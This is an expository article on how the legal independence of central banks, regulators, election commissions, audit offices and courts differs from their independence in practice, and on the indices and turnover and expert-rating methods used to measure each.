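# The gap between formal and actual independence of public institutions

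## What formal and actual independence are, and how they come apart

Most countries leave some public decisions to institutions that elected politicians do not run from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, courts settle disputes, and separate bodies supervise banks, organise elections or audit the government's accounts. Constitutions, statutes and charters usually give these institutions some protection from political control, such as a fixed term for the person in charge or a ban on instructions from ministers. In practice, some institutions with strong legal protection still do what the government wants, while others decide freely despite weak protection.

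Political scientists distinguish formal (or de jure) independence from actual (or de facto) independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, a study of regulators in 17 Western European countries, define both in terms of political independence. An institution is politically independent to the degree that it takes its day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering through inducements or threats, and without considering politicians' preferences. Formal independence is the degree of political independence that the institution's legal instruments provide, and actual independence is the degree it has in practice.

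Under the definition's clause about preferences, a regulator that guesses what a minister would like and does it is not independent, even if the minister never contacts it. Such deference leaves little evidence, so researchers have to measure actual independence indirectly, for instance from the turnover of agency heads or from expert ratings. The definition leaves out how much power an institution has, which Hanretty and Koop treat as a separate feature. An agency with a tiny remit can therefore be fully independent within it.

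Cheeseman and Elklit (2020), in *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence*, first describe actual independence as the extent to which officials follow the formal rules in practice. Alone, this description would be too narrow. An institution without legal protection could have no actual independence, because there would be no protective rule to follow, and a government that used its lawful powers to pressure an institution would not count as interfering. They then describe actual independence as a commission's freedom to act from day to day without undue interference, which is close to Hanretty and Koop's meaning.

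Regulated firms, like politicians, might want to control their regulator. They have money and expertise, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulators tend to serve the firms they regulate, which economists call capture. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, therefore assess actual independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately. They suggest that the two are linked, since an agency controlled by a minister has less room to serve the firms. But an agency that is independent of politicians may still not be independent of firms, or may not appear to be. The Swiss Competition Commission was independent of politicians, but a study of newspaper coverage from 2006 and 2007 found that this was not enough to make it credible in the press, plausibly because it did not appear independent of the companies it policed.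 Hanretty and Koop set industry influence aside, and most research on the gap likewise uses "independence" to mean independence from politicians.

### The institutions and why governments create them

This research covers five kinds of institution. One is the central bank, which sets monetary policy, mainly through interest rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists price stability and full employment as the aims of that policy, and financial stability, payments and banknotes among the bank's other duties. A government close to an election has a motive to keep rates low. Businesses and unions know this, so they put little trust in its promises about inflation. Those promises are more believable when unelected officials set rates.

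A regulatory agency is a public body outside the ministerial hierarchy that makes and enforces rules for a sector such as energy, telecoms or finance. Here too, credibility is one reason for independence. When a state opens a former monopoly to competition, private investors will stay away if they expect ministers to favour the old state company. Governments that fear losing office may also want to stop their successors from reversing their policies. Governments copy each other as well, and once independent regulators had become common, refusing to create one was harder to justify than creating one. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that imitation best explains why so many countries created such agencies, while credibility helps to explain why some agencies received more formal independence than others.

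An electoral management body (EMB) runs or supervises elections. *Independence in Electoral Management*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, explains that the governing party is a contestant and that fair competition needs impartial management. By International IDEA's count, which Cheeseman and Elklit cite, about 63 per cent of EMBs are institutionally independent of the executive, 23 per cent are part of it and 13 per cent combine the two models.

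A supreme audit institution (SAI), such as an auditor general or a court of accounts, audits public spending because ministries cannot convincingly audit themselves. Courts decide disputes and enforce legal rights, including rights against the current government. If the government could dictate judgments, it would be deciding cases to which it is a party.

The founders of independent institutions may have less public-spirited aims. Desatova and Alexander (2021), in *Election commissions and non-democratic outcomes*, trace Thailand's election commission to reforms in the late 1990s that created several formally independent watchdogs. In their account, the country's old elite (the monarchy, military and bureaucracy) wanted these bodies to protect it from elected politicians.

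### From statute to outcome

The usual argument for independent institutions is that they produce better policy. Hanretty and Koop point out that this assumes a long causal chain, in which statutory provisions lead to independent behaviour, that behaviour shapes decisions, and those decisions improve outcomes.

A public institution can be formally independent without being independent in practice. Thailand's election commission has a constitutional guarantee of independence, non-renewable seven-year terms for its members and control of its own budget. Yet Desatova and Alexander found that it favoured parties close to the military junta in the 2019 election.

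Members who behave independently may also be unable to make independent decisions or have them carried out. Cheeseman and Elklit give the example of an electoral commission that has complete control over its budget, but too small a budget to safeguard the vote. Its members may be free of political influence, but they cannot decide to guard ballot boxes without the money to do so. In other cases the commission does decide, and political leaders refuse to comply.

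Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, and it had wide powers and more than 2,500 staff. Critics nevertheless blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008, and by 2010 the government planned to divide its duties among other bodies. Gilardi and Maggetti take the case as a sign that independence is not enough to prevent regulatory failure. They add that the performance of regulators is hard to study because their mandates are broad and often vague. Central banks have clearer goals, but Hanretty and Koop describe the research on the link between their independence and better policy as inconclusive.

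The gap between formal and actual independence concerns only how closely an institution's behaviour matches the independence its statute gives it, so an institution with no gap may still make bad policy.

### Channels of control

No statute blocks every way politicians can influence an institution. The main ways are appointment, removal, non-renewal of terms, budget, staffing, access to information, changes to the mandate and informal pressure.

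Control over appointments can undo most other safeguards. Thai law makes election commissioners hard to remove and keeps the government out of their selection. After the 2006 coup, the junta chose new commissioners itself, and later constitutions gave judges hostile to the main elected party more say over the choice. Secure tenure then shielded the commissioners from voters and elected politicians, who had the strongest reasons to hold them to account. Desatova and Alexander argue that formal independence made this capture easier to sustain. The people in control were largely outside party politics, which shows that generals, like ministers, can use appointments to control an institution.

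Removal is the most direct method. After the Greek general election of March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the Hellenic Capital Markets Commission, the financial markets regulator, and the agency's former head soon stood trial for negligence. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals, since most heads resign before a government can dismiss them. Governments much more often declined to renew a head's term. Portugal's government did not reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he had quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. Where the law permits a second term, a government can usually refuse one without breaking any rule, and heads who hope to stay on know this. Some heads do deserve to go, and Hanretty and Koop do not treat every departure as political.

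A government can also leave the head in place and put pressure on the organisation through its funding, staff or information. Steen Gade, director-general of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office; he thought it wanted to starve environmental work of funds. Late payment can do similar damage to a body with a fixed timetable, such as an election commission. Cheeseman and Elklit describe how a commission's secretariat, or staff seconded from elsewhere in the state, sometimes soldiers, can take over decisions that belong to the commissioners. Information matters most to auditors, who can examine only what ministries choose to hand over if they cannot compel them to produce their files.

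A government can also increase its control over an institution by changing the institution's mandate in law. The United Kingdom's Elections Act 2022 lets ministers issue a strategy and policy statement to which the Electoral Commission must "have regard". In *Why Electoral Commission independence matters*, written for the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, Garland (2025) regards this power as a setback for the country's democratic standing. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Democracy in Danger* (2025), ministers defended it as a way to make the Commission more accountable to Parliament. Whichever view is right, a measure like this directly lowers formal independence, so political control can grow while the gap between formal and actual independence stays the same.

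Informal pressure is the hardest channel to document. When British ministers declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading in 2000, the *Financial Times* reported a whispering campaign against him, apparently with some ministers' approval. Some observers thought his real offence was refusing politically inspired inquiries into industries where he saw no evidence of wrongdoing. Election commissioners in some countries face outright threats.

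Cheeseman and Elklit see nothing wrong in principle with ordinary accountability, such as requiring a commission to file accounts or explain itself to parliament. They also accept that a commission of party nominees can count as formally independent if the parties balance one another. They are concerned about the use of such arrangements to steer the commission's decisions.

### A gap in either direction

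Venezuela's constitution makes the National Electoral Council an independent branch of government, but the Carter Center, a US-based organisation that observes elections abroad, found that the government controlled the council going into the presidential election of July 2024. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes how the council favoured the ruling party and declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51.2 per cent of the vote. The council had still not published results for individual polling stations when the report appeared. The opposition posted online thousands of result forms printed by the voting machines, which showed a clear victory for its candidate, Edmundo González.

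In Denmark, a government ministry coordinates elections, issues the detailed rules and proposes electoral legislation, while municipalities run the voting. Two advisers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, held three days of interviews shortly before the general election of March 2026. Everyone they met expressed very high trust in the professionalism and integrity of the administration, and ODIHR (2026) saw no need for an observation mission. Such interviews are better evidence of reputation than of conduct, and Danish law has real gaps, such as the lack of any appeal against administrative decisions while the election is under way. Still, the advisers also interviewed representatives of political parties, who would have good reason to complain about a biased ministry.

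Desatova and Alexander group Sweden and Norway with Denmark, and Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand with Venezuela. Among 16 European regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti discuss, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority also appear freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency appear less free. These comparisons are rough, because the legal and practical scores use different scales. But Sweden has an agency of each kind, so the gap cannot be purely a national trait.

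### Powers that ministers seldom use

Some institutions are more independent in practice than their statutes suggest because of how the statutes were drafted. Hanretty and Koop, drawing on a 1987 work by Thornton, note that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad discretionary powers for unexpected situations and don't intend them to be used regularly. Scores based on the text of such statutes will tend to understate independence.

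In Australia, section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 lets the government overrule the central bank by an order of the Governor-General. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1* (2024), on a bill to reform the bank, records that no government has ever used this power. An independent review recommended repealing it in 2023, arguing that political intervention in monetary policy had brought higher inflation elsewhere. In evidence that appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* on the same bill, the economist Steven Hamilton called the power a check that might be needed in a national crisis or a serious dispute between bank and government. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) kept the override, repealing only the first subsection of section 11. The government had also made a political promise in a 1996 joint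 statement, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, that it "intends to respect the Bank's independence".

If ministers never used a power over the bank, they may have chosen to leave it alone, or its board may have taken care never to provoke them. By Hanretty and Koop's definition, the board was independent only if it did not weigh ministers' wishes. A single case rarely shows which explanation is right, and it cannot show how large the gap between formal and actual independence usually is, what predicts it, or whether law can narrow it.

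## Scoring independence on paper

To compare formal and actual independence across many institutions, researchers need a number for each. Formal independence is easier to measure, because anyone can read a statute. Researchers choose the provisions that seem to matter, such as the length of a central bank governor's term, and give each possible version of a provision a code between 0 (least independent) and 1 (most independent). They then choose a weight for each provision and add up the weighted codes. These choices all involve judgement, and different judgements can change how the same laws rank. Similar scales exist for courts and audit institutions, including one from the World Bank, but most of the work has been on central banks.

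### The 1992 index

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They coded only the written charters, deliberately leaving out what they knew about how governments applied them. Their index covers 16 provisions in four groups.

The governor's position has a weight of 0.20. This category covers the term of office, who appoints the governor, the grounds for dismissal and whether the governor may hold another government post. A term of more than eight years scores 1.00, a five-year term scores 0.50 and a term of less than four years scores 0.

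Policy formulation has a weight of 0.15 and covers who sets monetary policy, who prevails when the bank and the government disagree, and whether the bank has an active role in the government's budget. The bank's objectives also have a weight of 0.15. A bank scores 1.00 if price stability is its main or only goal and it has final authority when that goal conflicts with other government aims. It scores 0.40 if its charter adds an aim that might conflict with price stability, such as full employment.

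Limits on lending to the government carry the remaining 0.50 of the weight. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can cover a deficit with newly created money, so the index gives higher scores for bans on such lending, low ceilings, short maturities and market interest rates.

The code for objectives measures how far the law requires a central bank to put stable prices ahead of other goals. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reflect the bank's general independence from government. A bank with two legal aims could be just as free from interference by ministers as a bank with one.

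In a hypothetical example, Bank A's governor has a six-year term (0.75), is appointed by parliament (0.50), can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and may not hold another government post (1.00). These scores average 0.77. The bank sets monetary policy alone (1.00) and has the final say in conflicts over its objectives (1.00), but has no role in the budget (0.00). Conflict resolution counts for half of this group and the other two provisions for a quarter each, which gives 0.75. The bank scores only 0.25 on lending because its limits are loose.

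Bank B's governor serves four years (0.25), the finance minister makes the appointment (0.00), the executive may dismiss the governor at its discretion (0.17), and the governor needs the executive's permission to hold another post (0.50). These four scores average 0.23. On monetary policy, the bank only advises (0.33) and the executive makes the final decision, subject to due process (0.20). The bank also has no role in the budget, and the score for this group is 0.18. But its law almost bans loans to the government (0.90). Both charters combine price stability with a compatible aim (0.60).

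| | Weight in 1992 index | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Policy formulation | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lending to government | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| **Score with 1992 weights** | | **0.48** | **0.61** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **0.59** | **0.48** |

Bank B scores higher than Bank A with the 1992 weights, although ministers can choose its governor, dismiss him and overrule the bank. Bank A scores higher if the four groups are weighted equally.

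Cukierman and colleagues used the weights they considered most plausible, and reported that equal weights gave very similar results. This check offers limited reassurance because they had first condensed the 16 provisions into eight variables, five of which concern lending. Weighting the variables equally raises lending's share of the total from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Romelli (2024), in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, gives the same figure for a version of the index that Cukierman published in 1992.

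In the 1980s West Germany (0.69), Switzerland (0.64) and Austria (0.61) had the highest scores for the legal independence of their central banks, and Morocco (0.14) and Poland (0.10) had the lowest. The median was almost the same for industrial and developing countries, at about one third of the maximum.

### Newer indices for central banks

*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) keeps the 1992 codes and weights and extends the data to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. It also offers a version that weights the four groups equally, as in the last row of the table. The countries missing from earlier datasets tended to be more authoritarian and to give their central banks less legal protection, so earlier world averages were probably too high.

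Missing countries can also distort research on the effects of independence. Across her full sample, Garriga found that higher formal independence was associated with lower unemployment, though she does not present the link as causal. When she limited the data to the countries and years in either of two older datasets, the association was no longer statistically significant. The difference shows how much a finding can depend on which countries' laws were easy to obtain.

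Davide Romelli, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, extended the index to 42 criteria in six dimensions: the governor and board, monetary policy and conflicts with the government, objectives, lending to the government, the bank's own finances, and reporting and disclosure. Each dimension counts for a sixth of the score. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries from 1923, the date of the earliest law in the dataset, to September 2023.

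Weighting dimensions equally gives individual provisions very unequal weights. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), points out that the single question on price stability makes up 16.7 per cent of Romelli's index. The question of whether the bank may approve its own annual budget makes up 1.4 per cent, because it is one of twelve questions about finances.

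They also doubt that reporting duties belong in a measure of independence. Romelli includes them because he expects the executive to find it harder to capture a bank that must publish its results. But the US Congress imposed extensive reporting duties on the Federal Reserve in the late 1970s to reduce its independence from legislators.

Adrian and colleagues also find fault with the 1992 index. They calculate that a bank with no say in monetary policy can score 0.5 points on policy-making and lending combined if it is barred from lending to the government. A bank with full control of monetary policy scores only about 0.4 if it may lend to the government within strict limits. The 1992 index also gives partial credit for weak protection. A bank scores 0.15 of the 0.20 available if its own board appoints the governor for ten years and the governor may hold no other government post, even if the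 government can dismiss the governor at any time without cause.

The IMF index avoids partial credit by asking ten questions, each scored 1 or 0. A governor counts as independent only if all of the following hold:

- the term is longer than the electoral cycle;
- someone outside the executive takes part in the appointment;
- the government can dismiss the governor only for cause, and not over policy;
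- the post is paid;
- the governor may not hold another high executive office.

Only 25 per cent of 151 monetary authorities met this standard under their laws of 2020 and 2021 (2015 for 30 countries), and only 17 per cent met a similar standard for the governing board. But 58 per cent could set monetary policy without government approval and without government officials present.

To weight the ten questions, Adrian and colleagues asked senior officials at 193 monetary authorities to rate each one from 0 (should not be considered) to 5 (critical). They received 87 replies, 57 of them from governors, general counsels or heads of legal departments. The weights therefore no longer depend on the researchers' own views, but they still rest on opinion, and central bankers have an interest in laws that protect them. Richer countries also had more influence on the result, because the reply rate was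 86 per cent among advanced economies and 32 per cent among low-income developing countries.

The average ratings differ little, ranging from about 4.1 for a ban on short-term loans to the government to about 4.7 for the bank's financial independence. Weights proportional to these ratings would be nearly equal, and Adrian and colleagues left open whether the survey makes a statistically significant difference to the scores.

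### The rise in formal independence

Central banks have much more legal protection than they had forty years ago. The average on Romelli's extended index was 0.44 in the 1950s and 0.46 in the 1980s, but rose to 0.61 in the 2000s and 0.67 between 2018 and 2023. Romelli counts 370 reforms since 1923, of which 279 raised a bank's score and 91 lowered it. In Garriga's data, reforms were most frequent in the 1990s, mostly because newly independent and democratising countries were rewriting their laws.

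The two datasets give different impressions of recent years. Romelli finds that reform slowed between 2010 and 2015 and then resumed, with 35 increases in independence and only 7 reductions from 2016 onward. Garriga finds that the world average has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010. Of the 174 reforms she counts since 2000, 42 reduced independence. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela made large cuts, while Croatia, Lithuania, Morocco, Pakistan and Serbia made large increases.

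Garriga attributes her lower averages mainly to the extra countries she covers. Coding also matters, since her scores on the 1992 index have a correlation of 0.75 with Romelli's, which is high but still allows substantial disagreement. In a survey of the field summarised by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan conclude that independence has risen considerably in almost all countries, including recently, but they note Garriga's evidence of reversals. Neither dataset covers the years after 2023.

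Average scores also don't show which protections have grown. Romelli's scores for objectives more than doubled between 1950 and 2023, the largest rise of any dimension, though objectives are the part of the index least connected with freedom from politicians. Garriga finds that reforms since 2000 have not generally strengthened the legal position of governors, and in Latin America and the Caribbean that position has weakened. Many reforms that raised a bank's overall score lowered its score in at least one group of provisions. A government could therefore raise its bank's overall score by accepting a stricter inflation mandate while keeping its influence over who runs the bank.

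A single law can also move the average for many countries. In 2010 a reform of the Central Bank of West African States, which several countries share, raised its score on Romelli's index from 0.36 to 0.81. This brought the average for low-income countries close to that for high-income countries.

### Scoring regulators

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) applied the same method to regulation in 17 West European countries and seven sectors, from telecoms to food safety. His index has five dimensions, each worth 0.20: the agency head, the management board, relations with government and parliament, financial and organisational autonomy, and regulatory powers. Officials supplied the data by answering factual questionnaires about the rules in their statutes.

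The highest of the 106 scores was 0.83. About a fifth were 0, because a ministry regulated the sector directly. On average, utility regulators scored about twice as high as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment, but Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, higher than Spain's electricity regulator at 0.44.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop argue that this index and others like it rest on choices that nobody has justified. One is the order of the categories. Gilardi gives an agency 0.50 if parliament appoints its head and 0.25 if the cabinet does so collectively. But a cabinet with a parliamentary majority may get the same person appointed either way, and a parliament that divides board seats among its parties may produce a very partisan board.

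The scoring also spaces categories evenly, as if they were quantities. An agency earns 1.00 if its head cannot serve a second term, 0.50 if one renewal is possible and 0.00 if there is no limit. The hope of a second term may well make a head more obliging, but many heads will want to retire or move on after two terms, so the chance of a third may have little further effect.

The weights are arbitrary as well. Gilardi weights the five dimensions equally, but the one on the agency head has six questions and the one on regulatory powers has only one. Whether an agency shares its powers with another body therefore counts six times as much as whether a minister can dismiss its head. Hanretty and Koop, who treat an agency's powers as separate from its independence, would leave out the question on powers.

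Gaps in the law are also hard to score. If a statute has no provision on dismissal, the 1992 central bank index gives the full 1.00 for that item, while Gilardi gives 0.33. Both scores are guesses about what the drafters meant. Hanretty and Koop suggest that politicians who take an agency's independence for granted may not bother to write down every safeguard.

### Estimating the weights from the laws themselves

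Hanretty and Koop's alternative is a latent trait model, a statistical method common in educational testing. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's knowledge directly, so has to infer it from the answers. A question is useful for this if pupils who do well on the rest of the exam are much more likely to get it right than pupils who do badly. In their version, the agencies are the pupils, the legal provisions are the questions, and formal independence is the knowledge.

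For each agency and each provision, the model assumes an unobserved quantity

x* = α + βθ + ε

Here θ is the agency's formal independence, and α sets how easily agencies reach the higher answers on that provision. The discrimination parameter β measures how closely answers on the provision follow formal independence, and ε is random error. A larger x* passes more thresholds and puts the agency's answer in a higher category. The model estimates the thresholds and discrimination parameters from the data, so researchers don't have to choose the weights or the distances between categories in advance.

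Hanretty and Koop used survey answers from 175 agencies around the world. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for poor ones. To check the answers, they read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities and found a high level of agreement between the statutes and the answers.

Hanretty and Koop found that four of Gilardi's items had no positive link with the rest and dropped them: how the head is appointed, how the board is appointed, reporting duties to parliament, and exclusive powers over the sector. The last item makes up a fifth of Gilardi's score.

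Hanretty and Koop use the new measure to test whether formal independence predicts actual independence among West European regulators, and they list the discrimination parameter of each remaining item. A ban on the agency head holding other public posts has the highest value, 1.52. Limits on reappointment also discriminate well, at 1.06 for the head and 1.35 for the board. Rules on whether the head can be dismissed reach only 0.58. The source of the agency's funding and control over personnel policy are close to useless, at 0.13 each.

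A low value for funding means only that agencies with strong protection elsewhere in their statutes are not much more likely than others to be funded by industry fees instead of government grants. Politicians may still be able to use money to control an agency, and the head of Denmark's environment agency believed they were doing so when he resigned. The central bankers in the IMF survey rated financial independence as critical more often than any other item. A latent trait model identifies provisions that tend to occur together, but a rare or isolated safeguard may still be decisive in a dispute.

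Hanretty and Koop acknowledge the objection that theory might justify keeping an item regardless of the data, but they think too little is known about independence to make such exceptions. They do suggest, however, that the method of appointment may affect actual independence even though it is unrelated to formal independence.

The new measure changes some conclusions. Gilardi had found that as governments' risk of being replaced rose, they gave regulators more formal independence up to a point, and then less. When Hanretty and Koop applied their model to his data, the decline disappeared. Their scores also correlate slightly better than Gilardi's with another researcher's ratings of the actual independence of 16 European agencies (0.34 compared with 0.23). With so few agencies, neither correlation is statistically significant, so the case for the model rests mainly on its method.

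### What the text of a law leaves out

Better weights cannot make up for what the statute leaves out. No law covers every possible dispute between an institution and a government, and Cukierman and colleagues observe that the gaps are filled by tradition at best and power politics at worst. Many central bank laws had no separate rule for resolving conflicts with the government, so the researchers had to score that item on their general impression of the law.

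An index scores a power the same whether ministers use it every year or never. The Australian government, for example, has never used its power to overrule the Reserve Bank. Under the 1992 codes, a bank earns at most 0.20 for conflict resolution if the executive has final authority over policy. Garriga lists Australia, Japan and India among the large economies whose central banks were not formally independent at the end of 2023.

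In other countries, scores based on the law overstate independence because politicians are used to ignoring provisions that get in their way. Governments may even pass such provisions with little intention of keeping them. International financial institutions have encouraged central bank independence and financial markets have rewarded it, so a government can benefit from a good law even before anyone tests it. Gilardi raises the possibility that formal independence for regulators is sometimes only a "ceremony" that makes policy look legitimate.

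Argentina's central bank scored 0.40 for legal independence in the 1980s, above the median and well ahead of Britain's 0.27. Its governor had a legal term of four years, but by custom offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors lasted about a year on average.

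## Measuring independence in practice

Some researchers measure actual independence by counting how often an institution changes its head. This requires only a list of names and dates, with no reading of the law, and it produced the finding that Argentina's central bank governors lasted about a year on average. Other researchers ask people who know a country well to rate its institutions. A few have coded the political careers of central bank governors or asked audit institutions to report on themselves.

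### Turnover and political vulnerability

Two behavioural measures, both borrowed from research on central banks, need only the dates on which heads and governments changed. The turnover rate (TOR) rises as heads serve for shorter periods:

TOR = 1 ÷ (average tenure of the institution's heads, in years)

Political vulnerability (VUL) measures how often a new head follows a new government:

VUL = (changes of government followed within six months by a new head) ÷ (all changes of government)

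Hanretty and Koop count a new government after every election, change of prime minister or change in the governing parties. A government that wins re-election therefore counts as a new one, although it has little reason to replace an agency head it chose.

Suppose an agency has five heads in its first twenty years. Their average tenure is four years, so TOR is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The government changes four times, and a new head arrives three months after the first change, ten after the second, two after the third and ten after the fourth. Two of the four changes are followed by a new head within the six-month limit, so VUL is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. With a twelve-month limit, it would be 1.00. Hanretty and Koop repeated their analysis with limits of nine and twelve months and got largely similar results, but the link between formal and actual independence then fell just short of even the loosest usual threshold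 for statistical significance.

They collected the dates for 321 chief executives of 87 West European regulators from press releases and newspapers. The average TOR was 0.19, or a tenure of a little over five years, and the average VUL was 0.09. To combine the two, they expressed each as a number of standard deviations from its average, took the mean and subtracted it from 1, so that higher scores indicate more independence. The invented agency is 0.5 standard deviations above average on TOR and 2.9 above on VUL, so its mean is 1.7 and its score is −0.7. An average agency scores 1, and the real agencies ranged from −2.03 to 1.88.

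The reasoning behind VUL is fairly strong. When a head leaves soon after a change of government, the new ministers may have forced the departure, or the head may have resigned to give them a free choice. The law may also end the head's term when the government's ends, so each government picks its own head. All three suggest that the post is a political appointment.

TOR is a blunter measure, because heads also retire, find better-paid jobs or lose their posts for poor performance. It also depends on the legal term. If the invented agency's statute allows each head a single four-year term, then 0.25 is the lowest turnover rate the law permits and doesn't show that anyone left early. In earlier work, Maggetti avoided this problem by counting the share of heads who left before two-thirds of their stated term had passed. TOR correlates at 0.67 with his measure, which suggests that it does pick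 up early departures. It has almost no correlation (−0.08) with the average turnover of chief executives in each country, so it does not simply reflect how often people in top jobs move on.

The correlation between TOR and VUL is only 0.33. Hanretty and Koop attribute this largely to agencies with a VUL of zero, some of which had seen few changes of government. A zero can therefore mean that an agency's heads survived eight new governments or only one. Among agencies with a VUL above zero, the correlation is 0.56. Missing dates also add error, because Hanretty and Koop entered January when the sources did not give the month of an appointment, and a mistake of a few months can move a departure into or out of the six-month period.

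### Secure heads and obedient heads

The head of a public institution may stay for fifteen years because they are too well protected for any minister to remove. They may also stay because they do whatever ministers want, in which case they are not independent and no minister has a reason to remove them. A list of dates in office looks the same in both cases, a problem that researchers call observational equivalence.

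To use TOR, Hanretty and Koop must assume that low turnover, other things being equal, always indicates independence. They defend this assumption by looking at the agency heads most likely to be exceptions, those who served twelve years or more (about three normal parliamentary terms). There were only 26, and 18 of them ran agencies with a VUL of zero. Hanretty and Koop conclude that these 18 heads were unlikely to have been subservient.

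The study also examined the biographies of agency heads. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental agency and the longest-serving in the sample, successfully opposed a plan by Olof Palme's government to dam a river, and later served under two conservative governments. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator for several years under a Conservative-led government. Sir Gordon Borrie headed Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, much of it under the Conservatives, and then entered the House of Lords for Labour.

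Paulsson's case is the most persuasive, because he and the government disagreed on a decision. Borrie's later party allegiance reveals his sympathies, but a regulator can dislike a government and still avoid annoying it. The point about VUL is weaker still, because a head who adapts to each new government will also survive every change and leave the agency with a VUL of zero. An obedient head who serves for six or eight years would not appear among the 26. Maggetti's measure can't settle the matter, because it also counts departures. High turnover is therefore better evidence of political control than low turnover is of independence.

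Records of decisions can make a cautious court look independent. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, point out that a court can avoid conflict with the government by choosing its cases. It may then appear to decide freely, and the government may obey every ruling because none requires anything it would refuse to do. People who expect to lose may also decide not to sue. To distinguish free courts from cautious ones, researchers would need detailed data on individual cases, including those the court declined to hear, and no such data existed for courts worldwide.

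### Asking country experts

An expert who follows an institution closely may know that its head clears decisions with a minister, or that a court avoids certain cases. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has the largest collection of such expert judgements. It has enlisted more than 4,200 country experts, and about five of them separately rate each country on each question for each year.

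Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, set out the questions. One asks whether the electoral management body (EMB) has autonomy from the government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially in national elections. Experts choose one of five answers:

- 0: the government, the military or another ruling body controls the EMB;
- 1: the EMB has some autonomy, but favours the rulers on critical issues that influence the result;
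- 2: the EMB has some autonomy but is also partial, and the effect on the result is unclear;
- 3: the EMB is autonomous and impartial almost all the time, and any influence on it is too minor to affect the result;
- 4: the EMB is autonomous and applies the rules impartially.

The scale combines freedom from the government with fairness between the parties. These usually go together, but a commission that was free of the government and biased towards the opposition would have no obvious place on it.

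For courts, V-Dem asks how often the high court, in cases that matter to the government, merely follows the government's wishes regardless of its sincere view of the law. This is a direct question about deference, which cannot be measured by a turnover rate. Separate questions cover lower courts, government compliance with rulings, purges of judges, packing courts with extra judges, and politicians' verbal attacks on the judiciary.

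The question most relevant to audit offices is about executive oversight. Experts judge how likely it is that a body outside the legislature, such as a comptroller general, prosecutor or ombudsman, would investigate wrongdoing by executive officials and report against them. The answers reflect an auditor's independence only loosely. A country could score well because its prosecutor is willing to act, even if its auditor is not, and it could score badly if its auditor is independent but has no power to investigate.

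V-Dem also combines its ratings into broader indices. Its clean elections index includes EMB autonomy, EMB capacity and the experts' verdict on whether the election was free and fair (*Structure of Aggregation*). Using that index to test whether autonomous commissions produce cleaner elections would partly mean comparing the autonomy rating with itself. Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play?*, avoided this by building their measure of electoral integrity from specific abuses such as vote buying and ballot stuffing.

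### How V-Dem combines its experts' ratings

Two experts who agree completely about an election commission can still score it differently, because one demands more than the other before choosing the answer "almost". A third may know less about the commission. V-Dem therefore combines the scores with a latent trait model, the kind Hanretty and Koop applied to statutes, rather than just averaging them. The model treats each expert the way it would treat a question on an exam.

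Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that a commission has a true level of autonomy, z, on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives z with some random error, whose typical size is σ. The expert then converts this impression into a category by means of personal thresholds, where τₖ is the upper limit of category k. The probability that the expert chooses category k is

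Pr(k) = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

where F(x) can be taken as the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below x.

Suppose a commission's true level is 0.8. A lenient expert with a typical error of one third gives a 3 to anything between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula gives F(2.1) − F(−0.9), so this expert chooses 3 about 80 per cent of the time. A strict expert who is just as well informed gives a 2 to anything between 0 and 1.0, and chooses 2 about 72 per cent of the time. A poorly informed expert with the lenient thresholds and a typical error of 1 chooses 3 only 38 per cent of the time.

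The model estimates z, the thresholds and the errors together from the scores. If one expert consistently scores a country one category below the others, the model attributes the difference to strictness and corrects for it. If an expert's scores bear little relation to the other experts' scores, the model gives that expert less weight.

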